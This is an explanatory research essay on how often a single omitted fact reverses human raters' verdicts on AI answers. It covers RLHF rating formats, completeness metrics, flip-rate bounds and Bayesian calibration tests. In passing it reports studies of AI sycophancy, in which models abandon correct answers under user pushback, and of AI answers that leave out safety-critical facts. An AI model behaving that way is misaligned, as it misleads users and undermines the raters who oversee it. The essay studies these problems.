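# How often one omitted fact flips human judgments of AI-generated answers

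## Why a missing fact matters when people judge AI answers

AI developers rely on human raters to decide whether an answer is accurate, or which of two answers is better. They use these judgments to train, test and supervise AI models. A rater usually sees little more than a question and an answer, so if a relevant fact is missing, the rater has to notice that without help.

Suppose a user asks an AI system "Is coffee good for you?" and the answer lists antioxidants and mental alertness. Those benefits are real, and a rater approves the answer. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) use this question in *Contextualized Evaluations* to argue that such an answer would be unacceptable to users with certain health conditions, and they doubt that anyone can judge it properly without knowing who is asking. If the rater then learns that the user has high blood pressure and withdraws the approval,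 that is a flip, meaning a change of verdict from one category to another rather than just a loss of confidence. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that flip once raters receive a given kind of fact. It would show how far human judgments of AI depend on what the answers happen to include.

The evidence on coffee and high blood pressure is more mixed than the example suggests. The American Heart Association's *People with very high blood pressure may want to go easy on the coffee* (2022) reports that people with severely high blood pressure who drink two or more cups a day could double their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease, but that the increase did not apply to people with lower readings. The review *The Role of Xenobiotic Caffeine on Cardiovascular Health* gives the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of these drinkers with that of people who drink no coffee, as 2.05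 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.59). It also cites a study of 6,076 older people with high blood pressure in which moderate caffeine intake was associated with lower cardiovascular mortality. *Debating coffee and hypertension* cites conflicting research, including a 12.6-year study in which moderate coffee drinkers had 2.8 times the abstainers' risk of cardiovascular events. A rater who is told only "high blood pressure" and rejects the answer may therefore be right or wrong, depending on how high the pressure is and which study one believes.

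### Who rates AI answers, and what for

People are often paid to rate AI answers. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workers produce the ratings behind the most popular models, often through specialist vendors, and a contract of about $500,000 is one of the smaller ones. Academic researchers tend to hire crowd workers through sites such as Prolific, and studies of medical answers recruit doctors. Ordinary users also rate answers when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

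In the simplest format, people judge whether something is accurate or inaccurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had crowd workers check individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The workers could search online and chose among five labels, including "Unsupported" and "Disputed". The researchers counted every label except "Accurate" as inaccurate. A worker given the coffee answer would see one sentence of it, perhaps the one about antioxidants, look it up and mark it accurate.

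In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie or saying how much better it is. On a five-point scale, the rater scores a single answer. Lambert's sample scale runs from 5, for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, down to 1, for one that is incorrect or unhelpful. Its description of a 2 includes the word "incomplete", so a rater who notices an omission can record it on this scale.

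Training mostly uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many pairwise choices, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer raters will prefer, and then adjust the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in an absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both coffee answers leave out blood pressure, the rater's choice carries no information about blood pressure. The rater probably picks the better-written answer, and training pushes the model towards similar answers.

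Evaluation uses the same formats to compare finished models. On the public site Arena, for instance, visitors see two answers and choose the one they prefer. Oversight, in which people check AI behaviour and output with or without AI help, also uses these formats. In some of the DeepMind experiments, an AI fact-checking assistant gave the raters information. The harm from a mistaken approval depends on the use. One error among thousands of training comparisons hardly matters, though a shared habit of approving incomplete answers does. In oversight, a single wrong approval can let a harmful answer through.

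### Omissions and false statements

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because it leaves nothing on the page to check. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that contradiction can expose a factual error, but an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits and leaves out a dangerous interaction gives the patient no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to look elsewhere.

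The standard way of checking long AI answers inherits this blindness. A checker, human or automated, splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with outside evidence. The result is the answer's precision:

precision = claims the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, set beside it a measure of completeness, recall:

recall = relevant facts the answer covers ÷ relevant facts it should cover

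Suppose the coffee answer makes four claims, all true, and a good answer would have contained those four facts and a fifth, the warning about severe hypertension. Its precision is 4/4, but its recall is 4/5. A rater can count the claims by reading the answer, but the list of relevant facts has to come from elsewhere, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider a definitive list practically impossible to draw up, so they measure completeness against a fixed set of background texts. Jafari and colleagues add weights, with an AI judge scoring each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The weights help with trivia, but they help less with the blood pressure warning, which matters enormously to some people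 who ask about coffee and not at all to others.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. ChatGPT told a user that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. The source recorded 219 events, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Leaving out the 29 makes the share of analyzed events that climate change intensified look like 11% instead of 86%. The word "analyzed" makes ChatGPT's sentence false, but a hurried rater who looked for the numbers 25 and 219 in the source would find both.

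Experts can miss omissions too, if their scoring rules lead them to. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 clinical scenarios, most of which involve a conflict between an AI model's caution and a patient's need. In one, a patient with ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more asks how to taper off it. An AI evaluator following a detailed protocol found some harm from omission in 551 responses. A second AI judge, using a scoring rubric, rated 477 of those (86.6%) as having none. Two physicians applied the same rubric to 100 responses, and each agreed with the second judge at least about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the missed harm to the rubric, which limits how badly a refusal can score if it refers the patient to usable help. He chose the scenarios to provoke omissions, so the 86.6% is a poor guide to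 everyday answers, but the physicians' scores suggest that expertise alone does not correct for a rubric that undercounts omissions.

Automated checkers don't easily solve this problem. DeLucia and colleagues tested how well three AI models could judge whether medical answers were complete, using clinicians' assessments as the standard. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means perfectly separating complete from incomplete answers, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

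### Three places where a fact can be missing

A fact can be missing from the answer, from the user's question, or from what the rater knows, and any of these could happen in the coffee example.

The answer could have included a line about severe hypertension, which is public knowledge that an AI system can be expected to supply. The EBU describes a similar gap in Microsoft Copilot's answer about the recovery of the sunken superyacht Bayesian. The answer did not mention that a diver had died during the work almost a month earlier, badly delaying the operation.

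No search would have found the user's own blood pressure, so the system could only have asked for it or qualified its answer with an "unless". Questions with such gaps are common. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare models. It labelled 18% as missing essential information and 76% as open-ended; some queries received more than one label. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed further context.

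AI systems do not reliably point out such gaps. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the rest to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A good response would acknowledge the missing information, qualify its advice or ask a question. In a blinded sample of 50 responses, one independent clinician judged that 52% did so and another judged that 70% did, while four AI judges gave figures from 66% to 84%. The test was small and the cuts were crude. Afrasyab's own audit found that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts in the sample were still answerable.

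A rater may know about the user's blood pressure and still approve the answer because they have never heard that coffee might matter. The DeepMind researchers screened their crowd workers for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. Even skilled raters would need time, and journalists in the EBU study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. Raters who can't find out what they don't know may judge an answer by how it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, regardless of whether those references were credible or relevant.

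The missing fact may belong in the question, such as "This user has high blood pressure," or in the answer, such as "Two cups a day may double the risk of cardiovascular death in people with severe hypertension." The second kind may also teach the rater something new. Some raters would need both facts before changing their verdict. If an experiment supplied only the first, these raters would not flip, and researchers could mistake their ignorance for a considered judgment.

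### How often AI answers leave things out

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers and with context, which covered missing viewpoints as well as missing facts, in 14%. Copilot, whose answers tended to be the shortest, had the highest rate of significant context problems, at 23%. The rate also ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another, and the EBU thinks differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain part of this kind of variation.

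Clinical notes allow a cleaner test because the doctor who checks each one was at the appointment and knows what it should contain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 356 notes that an AI tool had drafted from recordings of their own appointments in mid-2024. The physicians found omissions in 64 notes (18%) and invented information in 41 (11.5%). On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5, 45 of the 64 omissions scored 1 or 2, and seven scored 4 or 5. Most of the omissions would probably not have changed the overall judgment of the note.

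People also omit facts, though less often. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital ward records for poisoning patients. Records by GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications each, while physicians' own records averaged 0.68 omissions and 0.28 fabrications.

The stakes look higher when the AI system gives advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and its updated results include tests from 2026. Following a system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An omission here meant failing to recommend an appropriate action, such as a test or a treatment, which is not quite the same as leaving out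 a fact. Recommending nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, so there was plenty of room for this kind of error.

### The missing measurement

These figures count omissions, not flipped judgments, and an omission may be too small to change anyone's mind. We found no study that directly measures how often one omitted fact reverses a human judgment of an AI answer. To measure this, researchers would record a rater's verdict on an answer, give the rater one true and relevant fact missing from both the answer and the task, and ask for the verdict again. A comparison group would judge the same answer twice without learning anything relevant.

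Two of the four kinds of available evidence are experiments on belief updating and fact-checking studies. The experiments show how people revise an opinion when they learn something an earlier account left out, but the opinions are seldom about AI answers. The fact-checking studies examine statements that, like the coffee answer, are true but misleading without their context, though most of these statements come from people.

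The closest evidence comes from experiments in which raters of AI output learn something new. Malaviya and colleagues gave some raters added context about the user, but each rater worked either with the context or without it, so the experiment could not detect whether any individual changed a verdict. The remaining evidence is on how often raters disagree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. It provides a baseline for the other evidence, because a rater who rejects the coffee answer after learning about the blood pressure might have rejected it on a second reading anyway.

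## How a flip rate is defined, and what a calibrated judge would show

Suppose 100 raters each approve or reject an AI answer, then learn one omitted fact about it and judge it again. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Approves after the fact | Rejects after the fact | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved before | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Rejected before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
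| Total after | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Twenty-two raters withdrew their approval and 12 granted it, so 34 of the 100 verdicts flipped:

flip rate = (approve → reject + reject → approve) ÷ all verdicts = (22 + 12) ÷ 100 = 34%

The share of approvals fell by only 10 points, from 70% to 60%, because 22 raters flipped from approval to rejection and 12 flipped the other way. The net change therefore leaves out most of the flips. If 22 raters had flipped each way, the flip rate would have been 44% and the net change zero. The flip rate also differed by initial judgment, at 31% among the 70 approvals and 40% among the 30 rejections. Someone worried about harmful answers slipping through would mainly want the rate among approvals. Researchers would also need to subtract the flip rate of a comparison group that learned nothing relevant.

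Flips in opposite directions cancel out in real decisions as well. Medical researchers already use this before-and-after design, because a doctor can write down a treatment plan before a scan and again after seeing the result. *Impact of 18F-FDG-PET/CT on Clinical Management in Patients with Cholangiocellular Carcinoma* (Kiefer, Sekler and colleagues, 2021) compared plans before and after 43 scans of 27 patients with bile duct cancer. Doctors planned to treat in 16 cases before the scan and 24 after it, a net change of eight. But 17 plans had changed from no treatment to treatment and nine the other way, so 26 of the 43 plans (60.5%) had flipped. A scan result, like an omitted fact, adds one piece of information to a judgment someone has already made. But doctors tend to order scans when they are unsure, and the study had no comparison group, so 60.5% is probably much higher than we should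 expect for ordinary judgments of AI answers.

### Corrective and harmful flips

To say whether the flips did any good, researchers need a reference label for each answer. The same 100 verdicts might then divide like this:

| | Right after the fact | Wrong after the fact | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total after | 72 | 28 | 100 |

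There are 23 corrective flips and 11 harmful ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and the gain of 12 points equals the difference between them:

change in accuracy = corrective flips − harmful flips

This always holds, because the 49 verdicts that were right both times count towards both accuracy figures and cancel when we subtract. When there are only two possible verdicts, every flip is either corrective or harmful, so the two rates add up to the flip rate. A reader who knows the flip rate and the change in accuracy can therefore calculate that there were (34 + 12) ÷ 2 = 23 corrective flips and (34 − 12) ÷ 2 = 11 harmful ones. With three or more possible verdicts this fails, because a rater can flip from one wrong verdict to another.

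A flip rate of 34% could also consist of 17 corrections and 17 new errors per 100 judgments, with no gain in accuracy. Huang and Zhang (2026) criticise flip rates for AI models on these grounds in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed about 760,000 short exchanges in which a user pushed back on an answer by one of eleven models. A single flip rate does not distinguish between two behaviours they found on arithmetic problems. One model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

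Researchers can also report each kind of flip as a share of the verdicts that could have flipped that way. In the invented table, the fact corrected 23 of 40 wrong verdicts (57.5%) and made 11 of 60 right ones wrong (18%). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses these denominators for AI models, but it counts moves away from a right answer only when the user offers no new information, and moves to a right answer only when the user supplies evidence. It therefore leaves out cases where a true and relevant fact leads someone from a right verdict to a wrong one. Omitted facts are true by definition, so this is the only kind of harmful flip they can cause. A rater who rejects the coffee answer for a user with only slightly raised blood pressure may be making such a flip.

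Such a rater may have reasoned correctly. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* gives the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five one time in five instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, it will still show some other number four times in five, and Alice will then correctly lower her estimate to 9.6%, further from the truth. Averaged over the possible rolls of the loaded die, her estimate rises, but only to about 10.06%.

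### When different people see the fact

In many experiments, including the one by Malaviya and colleagues, each rater judges an answer either with the omitted fact or without it, never both. These experiments measure p0, the share of raters who approve without the fact, and p1, the share who approve with it. A flip then means that a rater would have judged the answer differently in the other group, and nobody observes that second judgment.

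Medical trials have the same problem, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, sort patients into those who would recover either way, those who would recover neither way, those whom the treatment helps and those whom it hurts. We can sort raters in the same manner. If t is the share who would approve both with and without the fact, then:

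approve → reject = p0 − t

reject → approve = p1 − t

flip rate = p0 + p1 − 2t

We don't know t, but it has limits. It can't be larger than p0 or p1, and setting it equal to the smaller of the two gives the lowest possible flip rate, |p0 − p1|. It also can't be negative. If p0 and p1 add up to more than 1, some raters must approve in both conditions, and t is at least p0 + p1 − 1. Setting t to its lowest value gives the highest possible flip rate, so that:

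|p0 − p1| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of (p0 + p1) and (2 − p0 − p1)

For the invented raters, with 70% approving without the fact (p0) and 60% with it (p1), the flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. For the bile duct cancer scans, the totals alone would allow 19% to 93%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives similar bounds for flips in one direction. The share of raters who go from approval to rejection is at least p0 − p1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. In the invented example, this is between 10% and 40%, and the true figure was 22%.

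Recruiting more raters doesn't narrow these limits, because they would remain even if we knew p0 and p1 exactly. Zhang and Richardson show that if both shares lie between 5% and 95%, even a perfect trial can't settle, at the 95% level, whether the treatment helped a given person, hurt them or made no difference. The limits become useful when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of raters approve without the fact and 93% approve with it, the flip rate is between 2% and 12%.

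Information about the raters or the answers can also narrow the limits on the flip rate. *What's the Harm?* (2022) computes the limits separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and then combines them. Suppose half of the invented verdicts concern simple questions, for which approval is 90% with or without the fact, and half concern medical questions, for which approval falls from 50% to 30%. The flip rate is then at most 20% for the simple questions and between 20% and 80% for the medical ones. Overall, it is between 10% and 50%. That range is still wide, but the maximum would be 70% without separating the two types of question.

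Asking the same person twice avoids all this, but a rater who has committed to a verdict may stick to it for the sake of consistency. Huang and Zhang found that AI models changed their answers to moral questions less often when the earlier answer was in view than when they answered afresh. If people do the same, a before-and-after study would understate how much the fact matters to a rater who sees it from the start.

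### The rating scale and the choice of fact

Merging categories can lower a flip rate but can't raise it, because any two judgments that differ on the coarser scale also differ on the finer one. In the DeepMind study, a worker who moved from "Unsupported" to "Disputed" would have changed the label but not the verdict, since both labels counted as inaccurate.

The flip rate in the scan studies depended heavily on which changes counted as flips. Kiefer and colleagues counted flips in 60.5% of cases when the only options were treatment and no treatment. Separating curative from palliative treatment raised the figure to 62.8%, and counting every change of plan, including a switch from one diagnostic test to another, raised it to 81.4%. In *Influence of [18F]FDG-PET/CT on Clinical Management Decisions in Breast Cancer Patients*, a similar study of 52 scans, the scan led to major changes in 34.6%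 of cases and changes of any kind in 78.8%.

On a five-point scale, the researcher has to decide where approval begins. If 4 and 5 count as approval, a drop from 5 to 4 is not a flip, but a drop from 4 to 3 is. In pairwise comparisons, the researcher has to decide whether moving from a preference to a tie counts as a flip. The wording of the question may matter as well. Huang and Zhang asked AI models the same moral questions in several formats and found that, in the yes/no format, pressure from the user shifted the answers towards "no", whether the models were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable.

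The flip rate also depends on which fact the rater receives. If the coffee answer leaves out ten relevant facts and only the one about severe hypertension would change a rater's mind, a fact drawn at random would flip the verdict 10% of the time, while a fact chosen to oppose the verdict would flip it every time. The fact judged most relevant might not flip it, because whoever judges relevance might rank the calming effect of a coffee break above the blood pressure warning.

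Someone who picks a fact to oppose the verdict can flip more verdicts when there are more facts to choose from. If each of 20 facts had an independent 5% chance of flipping a verdict, a fact picked at random would flip 5% of verdicts, but 64% of verdicts would have at least one fact that flips them (1 − 0.95^20). Real facts overlap, so the true gap would probably be smaller, but it is large enough for an interested party to exploit. A flip rate therefore means little unless the study also reports how it chose the facts.

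Even when a challenge adds no new facts, its form strongly affects how often a model changes its verdict. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, GPT-5-mini changed its moral verdicts 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when the user said nothing. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering an opinion, the rate rose by five points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13 points and the dispute by 22. Across ten models, there was almost no correlation between how easily opinions moved a model and how easily disputes did.

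### How strong a fact has to be

Whether a flip rate is too high or too low depends on how often a good judge would flip. The usual standard is a Bayesian judge, who starts with some confidence in a verdict and revises it by the rules of probability. Suppose the judge holds whichever verdict seems more likely, and thinks it is right with probability p. The odds that the verdict is right are p ÷ (1 − p), so 90% confidence means odds of nine to one.

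Now the judge learns a fact that counts against the verdict. Its likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable the fact is if the verdict is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule divides the odds by L:

odds after = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ L

The verdict flips when the new odds that it is right fall below one, which happens when L is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). To flip a verdict held with 70% confidence, the fact must be more than 2.3 times as probable if the verdict is wrong as it is if the verdict is right. At 90% confidence, it must be more than nine times as probable.

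Suppose a rater is 90% sure that the coffee answer is acceptable, and the fact about blood pressure has a likelihood ratio of 4 against it. The odds drop from 9 to 2.25, so the rater's confidence falls to 69%, but the verdict stands. If a second, independent fact has the same strength, the odds fall to 0.56 and the confidence to 36%, and the verdict flips. An experiment that gives each rater only one fact would record no flip, even though both facts reduce the odds by the same factor.

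These thresholds assume that the judge needs only a better-than-even chance of being right. An overseer who fears harmful answers might approve only those that are at least 80% likely to be acceptable. If this overseer initially thinks an answer is 90% likely to be acceptable, a fact with a likelihood ratio of just over 2.25 against it would be enough to withdraw approval. Careful overseers should therefore flip from approval to rejection more easily than the better-than-even threshold suggests.

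Because little evidence is needed to flip an uncertain verdict, a study's flip rate depends heavily on its mix of easy and hard answers. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in AI models. When a user stated an opposing opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger on moral questions where the model's repeated answers were split than on those where they all agreed. Yet there were so many questions with full agreement that they contributed about half of the overall effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Two studies could use the same judges and the same kind of fact and still report very different flip rates if one chose harder questions.

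### How often a calibrated judge flips

A rational judge doesn't expect new evidence to lower their confidence on average, because a judge who expected that should already have lowered it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that the present belief must equal the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. It gives the example of witch trials, which violated this rule because suspicion rose whatever the accused did. If she fled, her flight counted as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, people said the devil had held her back.

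This rule limits how often a judge can flip. Let D be the judge's doubt after learning the fact, meaning the probability that the original verdict is wrong. Before the fact arrives, the doubt is 1 − p, so the average of D must also be 1 − p. The judge flips only if D reaches at least one half. In all other cases D is at least zero, so the flips alone contribute at least one half times their probability to the average:

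1 − p ≥ ½ × probability of a flip

probability of a flip ≤ 2(1 − p)

If the fact settles the question, D can only be 0 or 1. Its average is then the probability that it is 1, so the judge flips with probability exactly 1 − p.

We can reach the same limit by counting corrective and harmful flips. Out of 100 verdicts that a calibrated judge holds with 90% confidence, ten are wrong, so at most ten flips can be corrective. If the judge is still calibrated after learning the facts, at least half of the flips must be corrective, because the judge flips only when the new verdict is at least as likely to be right as the old one. There can therefore be at most ten harmful flips, and at most 20 flips in total.

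| Confidence in the verdict | Likelihood ratio needed for a flip | Flip rate if the fact settles the question | Maximum flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | above 1.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 70% | above 2.3 | 30% | 60% |
| 80% | above 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | above 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | above 19 | 5% | 10% |

For raters with different levels of confidence, we can put their average confidence into the formula. The formula also changes with the approval threshold. The overseer who starts at 90% and approves only above 80% can withdraw approval up to half the time, because 20% doubt is now enough to withdraw it.

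Facts that leave some doubt can cause twice as many flips as facts that leave none. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a judge who believes that a defendant is innocent with probability 70%. A prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts in a tie, which gives a conviction rate of 60%, the maximum in the table. If ties went to the defendant, the prosecutor could still get as close to 60% as he liked.

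The extra flips do not improve accuracy. Before the investigation, the judge would acquit all 100 such defendants and be right about 70. Afterwards, the judge convicts 30 guilty people (corrective flips) and 30 innocent people (harmful flips), and is again right about 70. The investigation that reveals the truth causes half as many flips and makes every verdict right.

### Flip rates that are too high or too low

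Suppose a group of raters says it is 90% confident and then flips 30% of its verdicts. Calibrated raters with that confidence would flip at most 20%, so this group may be overconfident. If its verdicts are right only 70% of the time, facts that settle the question will flip 30% of them.

Someone may also have chosen the facts for the side they support. The limit assumes that facts support or oppose the verdict as often as the judge expects. A helper who searches only for objections breaks this assumption, and raters who treat each objection as if it had turned up by chance will flip too often. Raters who knew how the helper worked would give the objection less weight, because someone who searches hard enough can probably find an objection to any answer.

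Raters may also overreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If raters of AI answers do the same, weak facts will flip too many uncertain verdicts, and strong facts will flip too few confident ones. In a study that mixes weak and strong facts, these errors could partly cancel out and make the overall flip rate look normal.

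Raters can have an excessive flip rate without breaking Bayes' rule. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that average later belief has to match present belief only if people are right about how often each kind of evidence turns up. Without that assumption, any pattern of belief change is compatible with Bayes' rule, provided that the number of possibilities is limited and people don't rule them out in advance. A rater who wrongly thinks that AI answers rarely leave out important warnings could update correctly every time and still flip far too often. This hardly matters for oversight, because the rater's confidence is misplaced either way.

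The limit also requires the rater to answer the same question both times. A rater might first judge whether the coffee answer suits most people and then, after learning about the blood pressure, judge whether it suits this user. The rater could accept the answer the first time, reject it the second, and be right both times. Researchers could avoid this by asking from the start how likely the answer is to be acceptable for the particular person who asked, whose details the rater doesn't yet know.

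A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because 2(1 − p) is only a maximum. Raters who are 90% confident should never flip if every fact has a likelihood ratio below nine. Raters might also flip rarely because they already knew the facts or hadn't read them. For instance, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Impact of FDG‐PET/CT Following MRI Staging in Anal Cancer* combined six studies of patients who had already had an MRI scan, and found that adding a PET/CT scan changed 20.7% of treatment plans, with rates in individual studies from 0% to 38%. We can't tell from the 0% alone whether the PET/CT scans showed nothing new or the doctors ignored them.

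Low rates are more informative when the fact settles the question, because a calibrated rater with confidence p should then flip exactly 1 − p of the time. If raters with 70% confidence flip only 10% of the time instead of 30%, either they were right 90% of the time and underestimated themselves, or they kept wrong verdicts after seeing the proof. Comparing their final verdicts with the reference labels would show which, since in the second case many of those verdicts would be wrong.

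### A test that uses changes in confidence

Flips ignore most of what raters could report. A fall from 95% to 55% confidence doesn't count, while a fall from 51% to 49% does. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that uses every change in confidence and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If p is the judge's confidence before the fact and q the confidence afterwards, in the same verdict, they define:

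movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p) before the fact, and q(1 − q) after it

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% confidence, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at certainty. For a calibrated judge, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if they end up correspondingly more certain. This follows from the rule that the average of q is p. Expanding (q − p)² gives an average movement of (average of q²) − p². The average reduction in uncertainty is p − p² − p + (average of q²), which simplifies to the same expression.

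For example, raters might start out 80% confident. After learning a fact, 80% of them become 90% confident and the other 20% drop to 40%, which flips their judgment. Their average confidence remains 80%.

| | Share of raters | New confidence | Movement | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact supports the verdict | 80% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Fact opposes the verdict | 20% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
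| Average | | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Uncertainty was 0.16 at the start and falls to 0.12. The reduction of 0.04 equals the average movement, so these raters pass.

Now suppose that 40% of the raters drop to 40% confidence and the other 60% rise to 90%. The flip rate is 40%, the maximum for this level of confidence, so it does not reveal a problem. The test does, because average movement is now 0.07 while uncertainty falls by only 0.01. When all raters start with the same confidence, the excess movement equals (2p − 1) times the average fall in confidence, here 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A researcher could therefore start with the simpler check of whether raters' average confidence in their original verdicts has dropped. If it has, they were too sure at the start, they overreacted, or someone chose the facts to oppose their verdicts.

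Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait.

A related test checks whether current belief predicts the direction of the next change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, whose answers later became known, models that did this more tended to be less accurate. A rater with this habit would flip too rarely and would grow more confident whatever the added fact was.

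Random errors in reported confidence can make a calibrated judge fail Augenblick and Rabin's test. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, calculates that errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the movement at each step. If raters' reports are typically off by ten percentage points, this adds 0.02, half as much again as the genuine movement in the table. Augenblick and Rabin think plausible errors are too small to explain their forecasters' 20%, but raters who judge AI answers quickly may be less consistent.

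Augenblick and Rabin also recommend running the test on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 75 raters like those in the table. The test can't detect error in raters who start at exactly 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero. A rater who ignores the added facts altogether will also pass, with no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. To catch such raters, researchers would need to include some facts that settle the question.

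## What belief experiments show about missing and added information

The experiment in *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) comes closest to measuring a flip rate. In it, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and said whether the school should merge with another or stay separate. The full article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. A control group of 252 people read all of it. The rest read the neutral information and only one side's arguments, with 503 people reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate.

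The one-sided readers did not notice that anything was missing. They rated their information as no less adequate than the control group did (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.021 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1) and felt equally competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendations (0.71 against 0.65). Gehlbach and colleagues call this the illusion of information adequacy, in which people assume they know enough because they rarely stop to ask what they might not know.

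Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is too obvious to be worth testing, since the participants had no way of knowing about the missing arguments. They reply that people are often in the same position. A rater who sees only the coffee answer is certainly in that position, so asking raters whether they had enough information would probably not help researchers find the incomplete answers.

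### How many readers changed their minds

The recommendations depended heavily on which article people had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for it and 23% of people who had read only the case against. Half of each one-sided group then read a second article containing the arguments they had missed, and made a new recommendation. About 36% of those who began with the case for merging flipped, as did about 32% of those who began with the case against.

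These percentages describe changes by individual people. Both groups' final support for merging was close to the control group's 55%. It would have been 64% in one group and 32% in the other if the percentages only measured each group's final support for the side it had read about first. The correlation of 0.31 between first and final recommendations is also about what we would expect if a third of the readers had flipped.

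Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly predicted that people would stick with the side they read about first. The result is mildly reassuring for before-and-after studies because it suggests that committing to a verdict does not always make people keep it. The researchers suspect that people changed their minds easily because the school was fictional and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand. They contrast their result with a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment, a topic on which many people already held strong views.

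Since we know how many individuals flipped, we can check the limits we would have calculated from group totals alone. If the control group represents people who had seen everything, the totals are consistent with a flip rate between 33% and 57% for people who started with the case for merging, and between 32% and 78% for the others. The observed rates of 36% and 32% are at or near the bottom of these ranges, so almost everyone who flipped must have moved towards the newly added arguments. When an added fact clearly favours one side, the lower limit from a between-group experiment may therefore be a fair estimate of the flip rate, although one experiment is weak evidence for that.

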